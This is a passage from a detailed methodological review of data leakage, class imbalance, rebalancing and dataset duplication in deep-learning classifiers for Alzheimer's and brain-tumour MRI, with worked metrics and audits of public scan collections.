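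The benefit of training on more people varied between studies. In the depression experiment, Flint and colleagues saw no improvement beyond about 30 training people, and deep networks in the 2018 competition did no better than simple models when trained on about 1,000 people. For Alzheimer's disease, Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found a large improvement with more training people. They trained a three-dimensional convolutional network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's dementia from healthy people of similar age and sex. Their 1,272 participants came from ADNI, AIBL and a cohort in Singapore, with one scan per person. They varied the number of people available for training and validation, kept the same test sets of about 275 people, and repeated the experiment with 50 random splits.

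| People for training and validation | Average AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 997 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

With about 275 people in the test set and an AUC of 0.69, the random choice of test people produces a standard deviation in AUC of only about 0.03. Most of the scatter with 50 training people therefore came from which people were used for training. A small cohort makes a deep network less accurate and also makes its accuracy harder to measure.

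With 50 people, pretraining the network to estimate age from the scans of 53,542 other people raised the average AUC to 0.74, but the increase was not statistically significant. *Small-Data Deep Learning for Alzheimer-Spectrum Classification from Structural MRI*, a 2026 study of a small OASIS cohort, reports a similar AUC of 0.745 for distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition, using a two-dimensional network pretrained on photographs. That network performed close to chance at distinguishing healthy people from those with mild impairment.

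If networks trained on fewer people are less accurate, deep learning papers on Alzheimer's scans should report lower scores when their cohorts are small. An accuracy near 99% from 50 or 100 people is therefore more likely to reflect leakage, a lucky test set or an unusually easy comparison than an unusually good network. Tan and colleagues tested networks on whole scans, so their exact figures may not apply to slices, but the patient-level scores of Yagis and colleagues also fell when they reduced their cohort.

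## Class imbalance: rare diagnoses and misleading averages

A large cohort can still include very few people with a particular diagnosis, a problem called class imbalance. In the Kaggle version of OASIS-1, 285 of the 366 people have no dementia and only two have moderate dementia. This makes accuracy easy to misread, because the average mostly reflects results for the largest group. It also leaves almost nobody with the rarest diagnosis to test a model on.

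### The majority baseline

The simplest classifier ignores the scan and always gives the most common diagnosis. Its accuracy is called the majority baseline, which in the Kaggle collection is about 78% whether you count people or slices.

The 79.25% that Sifat and colleagues reached with a patient-level split is barely higher. If their test set had the same mix of diagnoses as the whole collection, the baseline would have classified about 41 of the 53 people correctly. The network classified 42 correctly, so training on thousands of slices added about one correct classification. Their macro-F1 of 0.435, on a scale from 0 to 1, shows the weakness much more clearly than the accuracy does.

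*Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example from obstetrics. One team predicted premature birth from the electrical activity of the uterus with an accuracy of 89%. Always predicting a birth at term would have been 86% accurate on the same recordings.

### One confusion matrix, several scores

A confusion matrix shows, for each true diagnosis, how often a classifier predicted each possible diagnosis. The one below is invented, but it has 53 people and the same accuracy and macro-F1 as the test by Sifat and colleagues. It leaves out moderate dementia because only two people in this collection have it, and a random test set of 53 people has a 73% chance of including neither.

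| True diagnosis | Called non-demented | Called very mild | Called mild | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-demented | 39 | 2 | 0 | 41 |
| Very mild dementia | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Mild dementia | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Recall is another name for sensitivity. Precision is the share of people given a diagnosis who really have it. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. With TP, FP and FN counted separately for each diagnosis,

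precision = TP / (TP + FP), F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN).

For non-demented people, recall is 39/41 = 95%, precision is 39/48 = 81% and F1 is 0.876. For very mild dementia, recall is 3/9 = 33%, precision is 3/5 = 60% and F1 is 0.429. The classifier never predicts mild dementia, so for that class recall and F1 are zero and precision is undefined.

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the recalls for each diagnosis, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores. Weighted F1 also averages the F1 scores, but weights each diagnosis by its number of people. Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement between predicted and true diagnoses exceeds what the same mix of answers would achieve by chance.

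| Score | Always "non-demented" | The classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.4% | 79.2% |
| Weighted F1 | 0.675 | 0.751 |
| Balanced accuracy | 33.3% | 42.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.291 | 0.435 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.27 |

Accuracy and weighted F1 look good even though the classifier misses nine of the 12 people with dementia. Balanced accuracy and macro-F1 reveal this failure, but they don't reveal every problem.

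Balanced accuracy doesn't show how few people each recall is based on. One more correct diagnosis among the three people with mild dementia would raise it by 11 points, to 53.9%, while one more among the healthy people would raise it by 0.8 points. It also doesn't reflect how many false alarms there are for each patient found. With a hundred times as many healthy people and the same recalls, the classifier would make 200 wrong diagnoses of very mild dementia for every three correct ones. Precision for that diagnosis would fall from 60% to 1.5%, but balanced accuracy would stay at 42.8%.

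Macro-F1 would fall in that case, because it includes precision. But an F1 of 0.429 could come from a precision of 60% and a recall of 33%, or the reverse, and a doctor would use those two classifiers very differently. Macro-F1 also gives no more credit for calling a patient with mild dementia "very mild" than for calling them healthy. The score also depends on which diagnoses the software includes in the average. If it counts moderate dementia, which nobody in the test set has, as a fourth diagnosis with an F1 of zero, the score drops from 0.435 to 0.326.

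A precision–recall curve shows how precision and recall change with the threshold for a diagnosis. If we combine the example's two stages of dementia, the classifier flags five people and is right about three, for a precision of 60% and a recall of 25%. A lower threshold would find more of the 12 patients, usually at a lower precision. Average precision summarizes the curve, but it is a poor measure of how many healthy people the classifier clears. Random ranking gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of patients in the test set, here 23%, so the same value can be good in one cohort and poor in another. AUC, by contrast, doesn't depend on how common the disease is, so it can be high even when most positive results are wrong.

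A high average can hide a weak result even under a slice-level split. *Four-Stage Alzheimer's Disease Classification from MRI Using Topological Feature Extraction* (Ahmed, 2026) classifies slices by counting the connected regions and holes that appear at different brightness levels. It used about 5,000 slices for each of the three larger groups and all 488 for moderate dementia. Before the final feature selection, its best model had an accuracy of 97.99% but a recall of 92.80% when averaged across the four groups. Since the three larger groups are almost the same size, these figures imply a recall of about 75% for moderate dementia, if the test set had the same proportions. Feature selection then raised accuracy to 98.19%, but Ahmed chose the features by their performance on the test set, so the gain is suspect.

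Classes with nearly equal numbers of slices can also have very different numbers of people. Ahmed's 5,002 slices of mild dementia come from 21 people, while the 5,000 slices of healthy brains could come from as many as 285.

### When image networks do not beat a table

*TriFuse-AD*, a benchmark for three stages of dementia, provides a more informative comparison. It uses one scan from each of 198 OASIS-1 participants aged 60 or over: 98 without dementia, 70 with very mild dementia and 30 with mild or moderate dementia. The age limit excludes the young healthy people who make the Kaggle version easier. Each model had 15 runs, using five-fold cross-validation split by person and three sets of random starting values.

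| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| XGBoost on tabular data | 0.474 |
| Structured model without images | 0.480 |
| TriFuse-AD, images and demographic details | 0.488 |
| DenseNet, images and demographic details | 0.497 |

No network that used only the images beat XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and works from a table of measurements. TriFuse-AD, an elaborate design that analyzes the brain from three directions, scored slightly below an ordinary DenseNet with the demographic details attached to its output. The difference was not significant (p = 0.55), and each model's scores had a standard deviation of more than 0.06 across runs.

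Always answering "non-demented" would give a macro-F1 of 0.22 in this group, so all these models learned something. The researchers attribute most of it to demographic details and brain measurements rather than to patterns the networks found in the images. Brain measurements also come from scans, so MRI is still useful, but with 198 people, a deep network added little or nothing to a few well-chosen numbers.

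### Two people with moderate dementia

The 488 moderate-dementia slices in the Kaggle collection come from eight scans of two people. OASIS made at most four scans per session, so each person must have contributed four scans, or 244 slices.

*A comparison of CNN architectures for Alzheimer's disease detection in single-view MRI*, a benchmark from August 2026, uses 100 of these slices for training, 200 for validation and 150 for testing. The slices come from two people, so at least one person must be in more than one set. The researchers split the data by slice. If they chose the slices at random, both people are almost certainly in all three sets, and about half of the test slices have another picture of the same slice, from the same visit, in the training set. Including slices a millimetre away raises that share to about 92%.

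Because there were few training slices, the researchers showed each one eight times per pass through the data, with small random rotations and brightness changes. Over 25 passes, each network saw 20,000 versions of the moderate dementia slices, all made from two brains.

The best network, VGG16, correctly classified all 150 test slices of moderate dementia and did not give any other slice that diagnosis. If the 150 slices were independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for its recall would be 97.6% to 100%. But they came from only two people, and with two correct out of two, the interval is 16% to 100% (the lower limit solves p² = 0.025). Even this interval is too favorable, because it assumes that the network was not trained on slices from either person.

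A correct design could train on one person and test on the other, then swap them. But the network would learn moderate dementia from a single brain each time, and the results would still give almost no information about recall. The confidence interval for recall would be 16% to 100% if both diagnoses were right, 1% to 99% if one were right, and 0% to 84% if neither were. Any recall between 16% and 84% would therefore remain plausible whatever the outcome. It would take 17 patients, all diagnosed correctly, to raise the lower limit to 80%.

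Other studies of these slices also report excellent results for the rarest diagnosis. When Akpinar and Oduncuoglu compared five standard networks on the three stages of dementia, the networks identified 98% to 100% of the 161 moderate test slices but only 31% to 64% of the mild ones. One explanation is that moderate dementia shrinks the brain more visibly. Another is that a network has to recognise only two brains to get the moderate slices right, while the mild ones come from 21. Both may be true, but slices from two people can't separate them. (The recall of about 75% in Ahmed's study suggests that not every method finds these two brains easy to recognise.)

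The same difficulty affects the smaller Kaggle collection, which very probably shows the same two patients. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification* tested on nine slices showing moderate dementia and classified all nine correctly. The researchers warn that nine slices are too few to claim reliable detection, since one error would lower recall by 11 percentage points. They also bootstrapped the test slices and obtained an interval of 94.8% to 97.3% for balanced accuracy. Because all nine answers were correct, that interval includes no uncertainty about moderate dementia, which makes up a quarter of the score.

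Only two people have moderate dementia, and weighting, copying or rotating their slices does not add a third. Researchers can merge moderate dementia with a neighbouring stage or make no claim about it. Sifat and colleagues merged all three stages for their experiment on whole scans, which gave them 100 people with dementia and 135 without. *TriFuse-AD* combined only the mild and moderate stages. However, a good result for the combined group of 30 may come entirely from the 28 people with mild dementia.

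### Copies made before the split

Researchers often try to correct an imbalance by changing the training data. Random oversampling repeats examples of the rare diagnosis, and random undersampling discards examples of the common one. Augmentation can also supply extra images of the rare diagnosis. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new examples between existing ones. It takes an example x of the rare diagnosis, picks one of its nearest neighbours x′ with the same diagnosis, and calculates

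new example = x + λ(x′ − x),

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1.

SMOTE creates synthetic cases by blending real ones. Blending two patients' blood tests gives values between theirs, but blending two brain images gives one slice faintly overlaid on another. The hybrid network study abandoned SMOTE because, unless the two brains are aligned, the blend does not correspond to any possible anatomy.

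As with Rumala's late split, copies of test cases end up in the training set unless researchers split the data first and then rebalance only the training portion. Fully balancing the Kaggle collection by random oversampling would take about 138 copies of each moderate slice. If the balanced collection were then split at random, almost every moderate test slice would have an identical copy in the training set.

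Vandewiele and colleagues measured the effect of this mistake on data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 cases with five random numbers each and labelled a random 10% positive. A classifier had an AUC of 0.49 without oversampling, 0.48 when they applied SMOTE to the training data after the split, and 0.95 when they applied it before the split. If SMOTE made the two groups equal, it added 8,000 positive cases to the original 1,000, so eight out of nine positive test cases were artificial and lay between points that were mostly in the training data.

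Vandewiele and colleagues then examined published work on premature birth. Many researchers had used the same public database, which has one recording from each of 300 women, 38 of whom gave birth early. Splitting the original recordings at random would therefore not have put the same woman in both the training and test sets. But 11 studies with very good results appeared to have oversampled before splitting, and the team rebuilt those studies' methods as closely as they could.

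Seven of the 11 studies reported AUCs, which ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. When the team rebuilt these seven methods and oversampled before splitting the data, the AUCs were 0.92 to 0.99. When they oversampled after the split, the AUCs fell to between 0.47 and 0.62. Some details of the original methods were missing, but the team filled them in as favourably as possible, so small differences in the reconstruction are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

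A data set can already have this problem when a researcher downloads it. *Augmented Alzheimer MRI 4-Classes Dataset* (Li, 2026) contains 12,800 images, 3,200 for each diagnosis, including rotated, shifted and brightened copies. The smaller Kaggle collection has 3,200 non-demented images but only 64 of moderate dementia. If Li started from that collection, as the matching count of 3,200 suggests, the augmented set has about 50 versions of each moderate dementia image. A random split will put versions of the same image in both the training and test sets.

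Splitting by person would still work after simple copying or rotation, provided that each copy stays labeled with the person it came from. It would not work after SMOTE, because an artificial case can be made from two real cases, one in the training data and one in the test data.

### The dispute over rebalancing

Researchers disagree about whether rebalancing helps, even when they rebalance only the training data. The argument for it is that a network can reach a low training error while ignoring a rare diagnosis. Networks adjust their weights after each small batch of images. In the hybrid network's training data, 1% of the slices showed moderate dementia, so without rebalancing, about half of all batches of 64 would contain no such slices.

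That study seems to provide strong support. Without correction, the network found 3% of the mild slices and none of the moderate ones, with 63% accuracy. After the researchers repeated real slices up to ten times and weighted errors on rare diagnoses more heavily, it found 93% of the mild slices and all the moderate ones, with 95.9% accuracy. With SMOTE, accuracy was 70.5%.

But when the researchers trained the rebalanced network three more times, its accuracy was 52%, 29% and 53%. One of those runs used the same random seed as the original. The researchers could not explain the discrepancy and called for an audit of their own code and training logs. If one method can score from 29% to 96%, a single run of each alternative is not enough to choose between them.

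Vandewiele and colleagues offer better evidence. Correct oversampling raised the AUC for predicting premature birth in all 11 of the methods they rebuilt, by 0.016 to 0.112, but the resulting AUCs were still only 0.47 to 0.62. With 38 premature births, an AUC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.10, although comparisons on the same women are more precise.

The case against rebalancing is that it distorts probabilities. Suppose 5% of people have a disease and researchers rebalance the training data to 50%. A model that learns the new data perfectly will multiply everyone's odds of disease by

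(0.50/0.50) / (0.05/0.95) = 19.

The model then gives a patient with a true risk of 5% a probability of 50%, and a patient with a true risk of 20% a probability of 83%. The patients' ranking does not change, so neither does the AUC. Sensitivity at the usual 50% threshold rises only because that threshold now corresponds to a true risk of 5%. The researchers could have achieved the same sensitivity by lowering the threshold to 5% without changing the data.

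*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) simulated the effects of oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE on logistic regression. All three made the models strongly overestimate the risk of the rarer outcome, without making them better at ranking patients by risk. Carriero and colleagues (2025) extended the simulations to other kinds of model and found that standard recalibration could not fully correct the risk estimates.

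Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested whether this also happens with real patients. They used ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 people, with outcomes such as diabetes, low blood sugar and death in intensive care. They trained each model on the original data and on three rebalanced versions, but always tested it on data with the original mix. Compared with no correction, the AUC fell by 0.002 with random oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score, here based only on the probability of the outcome, rose by between 0.029 and 0.080. These are large increases, since giving everyone a risk of 5% when 5% of people have the outcome results in a Brier score of only 0.0475.

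*Stop Oversampling for Class Imbalance Learning*, a 2022 critical review, goes further and rejects all synthetic oversampling, arguing that artificial cases can produce good results on paper but poor ones in practice. The evidence for this broader claim is weaker for brain scans, because Andersen and colleagues worked with clinical measurements, not images, and most of their data sets had thousands of cases. A convolutional network has to learn its own features, so it might benefit from training on rare cases more often even if a model given ready-made measurements does not.

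Researchers who rebalance their training data can test whether it helps their network by also training it on the original data and comparing the two versions at thresholds that give the same specificity. If the rebalanced version doesn't detect more patients with the rare diagnosis, rebalancing hasn't helped, and it has probably made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

### What a positive result means in a clinic

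The mix of diagnoses also determines how much a doctor can rely on a result. The share of people in a population who have a disease is its prevalence. The positive predictive value is the chance that someone with a positive result really has the disease. It is the same as precision, but it should refer to the population in which doctors will use the test:

PPV = sensitivity · prevalence / [sensitivity · prevalence + (1 − specificity) · (1 − prevalence)].

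The table applies a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to 1,000 people in two settings.

| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients correctly flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Patients missed | 50 | 5 |
| Positive results that are right | 90% | 32% |
| Negative results that are right | 90% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Majority baseline | 50% | 95% |

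The classifier works equally well in both settings, but at 5% prevalence about two out of three positive results are wrong. Labeling everyone healthy would be more accurate, but it would find no patients.

Many experiments test on equal numbers of patients and controls, so their precision applies only where half the people have the disease. The August 2026 benchmark used 150 test slices for each of its four diagnoses, so three quarters of them came from people with dementia. VGG16 flagged 441 of those 450 slices as some stage of dementia, along with 18 of the 150 healthy ones, so 96% of its positive results were right. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that share would fall to 70% at the collection's original mix of slices and to 30% at a prevalence of 5%.

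The researchers regard the network's tendency to err towards a dementia diagnosis as an advantage, because sending a healthy person for further examination is better than missing a patient. That is reasonable in a memory clinic, where many of those examined are ill. In a screening programme with a prevalence of 5%, the network would flag more than two healthy people for further examination for every patient it detected.

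At that prevalence, a classifier with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.5% for 90% of its positive results to be correct. To demonstrate that specificity with a 95% confidence interval, researchers would have to test at least 736 healthy people and get no false positives. OASIS-1 has 416 participants, including the patients.

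## Reviews of published studies and audits of public scan collections

Controlled experiments show how much leakage can raise a score, but not how often it has done so in published work. Reviewers have tried to find out by checking how each paper divided its data. Other researchers have searched the public scan collections for duplicate images, shared patients and other clues that reveal the diagnosis.

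### How common leakage is in published studies

Alongside their experiments, Wen and colleagues surveyed papers that used convolutional networks to detect Alzheimer's disease on MRI. They judged that more than half may have had leakage, but many papers described their split too vaguely to be sure. They counted as leakage slice-level splits, augmentation or feature selection before the split, pretraining on people who later appear in the test set, and the lack of an independent test set.

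*Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a 2025 review, sorted 44 studies by risk. A study was low risk if its authors explicitly confirmed a split by person and it had no other major problem. It was moderate risk if the description was unclear, and high risk if it split the data by slice or brain region, had no held-out data, or had several serious flaws.

| Risk of leakage | Studies | Range of accuracies | Mean accuracy | Tested on an independent data set |
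|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27 | 66–90% | 78.5% | 5 |
| Moderate | 11 | 85–96% | 91.3% | 2 |
| High | 6 | 95–99% | 97.1% | 0 |

By this count, six of the 44 studies probably had leakage and another 11 may have had it, a total of 39%. That is lower than the share Wen and colleagues found, but the two reviews used different criteria. The 2025 review also searched for papers that mention interpretability, so its studies may not be typical of the field. Only two of the 44 split their data by person, tested on an independent data set and adjusted for confounders such as age and scanner. Thirty-five did not adjust for confounders.

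Testing on an independent data set may be even rarer than the table suggests. Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues (2026), in *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, reviewed 278 studies and found that only about 4% had used an independent cohort, compared with 16% in the 2025 review. The 16% comes from 7 of 44 studies and has a 95% interval of 7% to 30%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Menezes and colleagues also included older machine-learning methods and may have defined independence more strictly. Their collection is not complete either, since their search returned 568 records for all kinds of machine learning, while the 2025 review found 2,368 for deep learning alone.

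Leakage also occurs in fields other than brain imaging. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, collected reports of it from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. The count includes only papers where someone looked for leakage and found it, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all papers have the problem.

### Has practice improved?

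The 2025 review reports that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. The earlier figure is based on only three studies, two of them at high risk, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 99%.

The later figure is two studies out of 21. The review found six high-risk studies in all, so the other two must be among the 20 studies from 2020, 2021 and 2024, a share of 10%. The share has therefore been flat since 2020, and the whole decline depends on three early papers.

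The review also found that splitting by person was more common in 2022–2023, when 15 out of 21 studies did it. If these are the same studies it rated low-risk, the figure for 2020, 2021 and 2024 is 11 out of 20. The difference between 55% and 71% could easily arise by chance in groups this small. The review includes only one study from 2024 and none from 2025, so it cannot show what researchers do now.

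### Why the comparison does not prove cause

Mean accuracy was 18.6 points higher in the high-risk studies than in the low-risk ones. This difference is not a reliable estimate of the leakage bias, because the studies differed in many other ways. Some used MRI and others electrical recordings of the brain, and cohorts ranged from 27 people to more than 2,000. Telling advanced Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing is also much easier than telling neighbouring stages of the disease apart. If the high-risk studies tended to be small or to have easy tasks, they would have reported higher accuracies even without leakage.

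The ratings may have exaggerated the pattern. The review does not mention hiding the accuracies from the people who rated the risk, and a score of 99% can make a vague methods section look more suspicious. Every low-risk study scored 90% or lower, and every high-risk study scored 95% or higher, which is a remarkably clean separation for such a mixed group.

The comparison could also understate the bias. If a model scores 90% on a test without leakage, leakage can add at most ten points, but Yagis and colleagues found gaps of 25 points or more with the same scans and networks. The evidence that leakage causes high scores comes from experiments like theirs, and the reviews show how many papers are exposed to the problem.

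### Slice collections without patient identifiers

A review that relies on what papers report can also miss leakage. In *Progression-Aware and Explainable CNN–Transformer Framework for Multiclass Alzheimer’s Disease Staging Using MRI*, Alsalem, Elbashir and colleagues (2026) report 98.97% accuracy for four stages of dementia with a protocol they call "leakage-free", meaning that they split the images before augmenting them. They describe the slices as organised by subject, but later say that the collection has no information for grouping slices by subject, so they could not have kept each person's slices on one side of the split.

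Their split probably also put copies of the same image in both the training and test sets. The image counts in their Kaggle collection are exact multiples of those in the smaller Kaggle collection of 6,400 images from 200 people, which suggests that the larger collection contains copies.

| Diagnosis | Smaller Kaggle collection | Collection used by Alsalem and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
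| Non-demented | 3,200 | 12,800 | 4 |
| Very mild dementia | 2,240 | 11,200 | 5 |
| Mild dementia | 896 | 9,856 | 11 |
| Moderate dementia | 64 | 6,528 | 102 |

Most likely, someone made between 4 and 102 versions of each original image. Alsalem and colleagues acknowledge that the repository contains augmented images, and they used all the available slices. If so, a random split would put versions of almost every test image in the training data, as with the augmented data set that Li released. A reviewer who checked only whether the team split the data before doing its own augmentation would have found nothing wrong.

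Akgündoğdu and Çelikbaş (2026), in *Nested Continual Learning with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Progressive Alzheimer’s Disease Classification*, were more open about the same limitation. Their main slice collection, from the data-sharing site Mendeley, has no verified patient identifiers, so they warn readers not to interpret the results as clinical performance. Their network performed three tasks in turn, from detecting dementia to separating its later stages, with AUCs of 0.976, 0.985 and 1.000. On OASIS scans split by person, all three AUCs were about 0.75. The drop is consistent with leakage but does not measure it, because the scans differ as well as the split.

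Researchers can sometimes recover missing patient identifiers if the images came from an older release that includes them, by matching each image to its original and copying the identifier across. Two teams have done this for brain tumour images.

### Duplicates and shared patients in tumour collections

Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, audited the public slice collections that researchers use most often to train brain-tumour classifiers. The main one, which Nickparvar released on Kaggle, combines three older collections. It covers three tumour types and a no-tumour class, and comes with fixed folders of 5,600 training images and 1,600 test images. Any leakage between these folders affects every study that uses them.

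To find duplicates, the team shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels, subtracted its average brightness and calculated the correlation between each test image and each training image. This correlation hardly changes if one copy is brighter or more compressed. They counted a pair as duplicates if the correlation was 0.98 or above, and found that 460 test images (28.8%) had a duplicate in the training folder. Raising the threshold to 0.995 still left 432, so the result does not depend much on the exact threshold. By comparison, Vangala and colleagues cite 3.3% for CIFAR-100, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

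The same search found no duplicates in a collection of chest X-rays, which suggests that the rule does not simply match any two images of the same body part. Perceptual hashing, a more common tool, does make that mistake. It reduces each image to a short code and matches images with similar codes, and it flagged 93% of the chest X-ray test images as duplicates.

Another tumour collection, SARTAJ, was worse. In its test folder, 22.3% of the files were byte-for-byte identical to a training file, and 65.7% had a near-duplicate.

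Searching for duplicates does not find different slices of the same patient. To find those, the team used the tumour slices from Li and Oluwadare's paired experiment, which come from the data-sharing site Figshare. The Nickparvar collection was partly built from these slices, and the original files still carry patient identifiers. The team traced 201 of the 1,600 test images to these files. Of the 201, 192 (95.5%) came from patients who also had slices in the training folder.

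The 95.5% applies only to the images the team could trace, an eighth of the test folder. The other source datasets have no patient identifiers, so their patient overlap is unknown. The matching seems sound because none of the 400 no-tumour images matched a slice from the Figshare collection, in which every patient has a tumour.

### 28.8% or 35.6%

Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, reported that 35.6% of test images had a near-duplicate in the training data. This is the same Kaggle collection in a slightly different release, with 16 more training images and a test folder of the same size. (Vangala and colleagues also give its total as 7,023 images, which does not match their own folder counts.)

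The higher figure probably reflects a looser definition. Asare first selected pairs with similar perceptual hashes and then accepted those with a correlation of at least 0.95. The lower threshold may let in some neighbouring slices that are not strictly copies. The distinction matters little for leakage, because a neighbouring slice shows the same patient and tumour.

The two audits agree closely on how many patients the training and test folders share. Asare traced 305 test images to Figshare, and 296 of them (97%) came from patients who were also in the training folder. Asare also found ten pairs of near-duplicate images with different diagnoses. If both images in a pair show the same slice, at least one of their labels must be wrong.

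### Why removing the duplicates hardly changed the scores

Vangala and colleagues expected the duplicates to have inflated the scores. They trained nine networks on the official training folder, three times each, and tested them with and without the 460 duplicates. Removing the duplicates instead raised balanced accuracy by 0.9 points on average, and the best network scored 95.0% either way.

They suggest three explanations. The duplicates may be harder than the other images. Twelve passes through randomly altered training images may be too few for a network to memorise them. Or the task may be so easy that memorising images doesn't help.

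Their attempts to decide between these explanations were inconclusive. Heat maps placed about the same share of a network's attention outside the brain for duplicates (29%) as for other images (28%), but this doesn't rule out memorisation, because a network could also recognise a duplicate by its anatomy. The team also tested two models, one biomedical and one general-purpose, that could not have memorised these collections because they had never been trained on them. The biomedical model was 3.5 points more accurate on the duplicates than on the other images, while the general-purpose model was 10.1 points less accurate, so the results conflict on whether the duplicates are easier.

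The stable score is less surprising because the remaining 1,140 test images still included slices of patients from the training folder and came from the same few sources. The experiment therefore compared one contaminated test set with another. Balanced accuracy can also hide the effect of easy duplicates. If a network classifies almost every no-tumour image correctly, removing some of them barely changes its recall for that class, and therefore its balanced accuracy.

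Asare removed more images, excluding near-duplicates and every image traced to a Figshare patient in the training folder, which left 773 of the 1,600 test images. On these, the accuracy of the six main networks was 3.5 to 4.2 percentage points lower, at 90.3% to 91.7%.

The difference in accuracy is larger when we compare the clean images with the excluded ones instead of with the full test set. The EfficientNetV2-M network made 67 errors on the 773 clean images and four on the 827 excluded images, so its accuracy was 91.3% on the clean images and 99.5% on the excluded ones.

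Even this difference does not measure leakage. The excluded images include nearly all those from Figshare, and these may be clearer. Many of the clean images come from sources with more errors, including SARTAJ, where the creator of the Kaggle collection found mislabelled tumours. To isolate the effect of leakage, researchers would have to keep the test images fixed and retrain the networks without the duplicates and the shared patients, which neither audit did.

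A score that stays high after duplicates are removed is weak evidence that a benchmark is sound. The score could stay high because there is no leakage, because other slices from the same patients are in both the training and test sets, or because the model uses a clue unrelated to duplicates or patients.

### Reading the diagnosis from the file

Almost all the no-tumour images in the tumour collection come from an older collection called Br35H, while most of the tumour images come from elsewhere. A classifier that could identify an image's source could therefore often predict the diagnosis from the source alone.

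Vangala and colleagues tested how well an image's source predicts its class by training a simple classifier only on properties of the image files, such as width, height, file size and compression settings. It separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%, compared with 96.7% for ResNet50 and 98.9% for the best network. It distinguished all four classes with a balanced accuracy of 65.2%, where guessing would give 25%.

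Asare's counts by source support this result. In the test folder, 391 of the 400 no-tumour images came from Br35H, compared with only 96 of the 1,200 tumour images. A rule that calls every Br35H image healthy and every other image a tumour would have a balanced accuracy of

(391/400 + 1,104/1,200) / 2 = 94.9%.

This doesn't prove that the networks used the source. They receive resized images without the file size or compression settings, but they could still pick up traces of the source, such as sharpness, contrast or cropping. When Asare blanked out everything except the brain, accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points. When only the background was left, it dropped to between 26% and 40%, not far above guessing. The networks evidently relied mainly on the brain region, but contrast and sharpness affect that region too.

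The errors of EfficientNetV2-M give more reason to suspect that the network associated the look of Br35H images with healthy brains. It classified every no-tumour image correctly, so all 38 of its errors on Br35H images must have been on the 96 that showed tumours. That is an error rate of 40%, compared with one error in 305 tumour images from Figshare. But the Br35H tumours may also be harder to classify, and the network may have mistaken some of them for other types of tumour rather than for healthy brains.

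As with age in the Kaggle version of OASIS-1, splitting by patient would not fix this problem.

The chest X-rays show why researchers should run this check on the test set they actually use. A classifier given only file properties predicted the diagnosis with a balanced accuracy of 99.2% in cross-validation within the training folder. When trained on that folder and tested on the official test folder, it scored 49.6%, no better than chance.

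### Collections that contain each other

Researchers often test their network on a second public collection to show that it works on new data. The test doesn't show this if the collections share images. Vangala and colleagues found that 82.9% of SARTAJ is also in the Nickparvar collection, an overlap that was predictable from the documentation, which lists SARTAJ as a source. They also found that the Nickparvar collection contains 48.6% of a 253-image collection that researchers commonly use for such tests.

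Documentation is not always reliable. BDNeuro-MRI, a separately published collection, contains 5,941 images documented as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh. Asare found that 71.8% were near-duplicates of images in the Kaggle collection, and only 1,675 were usable for an independent test.

A network tested on such a collection without this check is tested largely on images it may have trained on. The two Kaggle collections of dementia slices pose a similar risk because they very probably show the same OASIS-1 participants, even if no two files are identical.

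### One person under several identifiers

Research archives usually record who was scanned, which allows a patient-level split, but the split works only if each person has a single identifier. In *Identity-Duplication Auditing in National-Scale Neuroimaging Repositories*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was true in a repository that combines 21 data sets, including ADNI. The repository has 95,129 scans and lists 40,218 identifiers.

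A person can acquire several identifiers for ordinary reasons. A study may issue new ones to protect privacy while older records remain in circulation. Institutions copy data from each other. Some volunteers join more than one study, and the paper cites one person who was screened at seven or more sites within a year.

The team first looked for scans with exactly the same voxels and found 1,316 groups, covering 2.8% of all scans. To find different scans of the same person, they trained a network to turn each scan into 512 numbers, with similar numbers for scans of one person. This produced 9,802 candidate pairs with different identifiers. A researcher looked at each pair and judged 5,123 of them likely to show the same person. The accepted pairs formed 1,275 groups, each apparently one person, with a total of 2,570 identifiers, or 6.4% of those in the repository. In 82% of the groups, the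 identifiers came from more than one data set.

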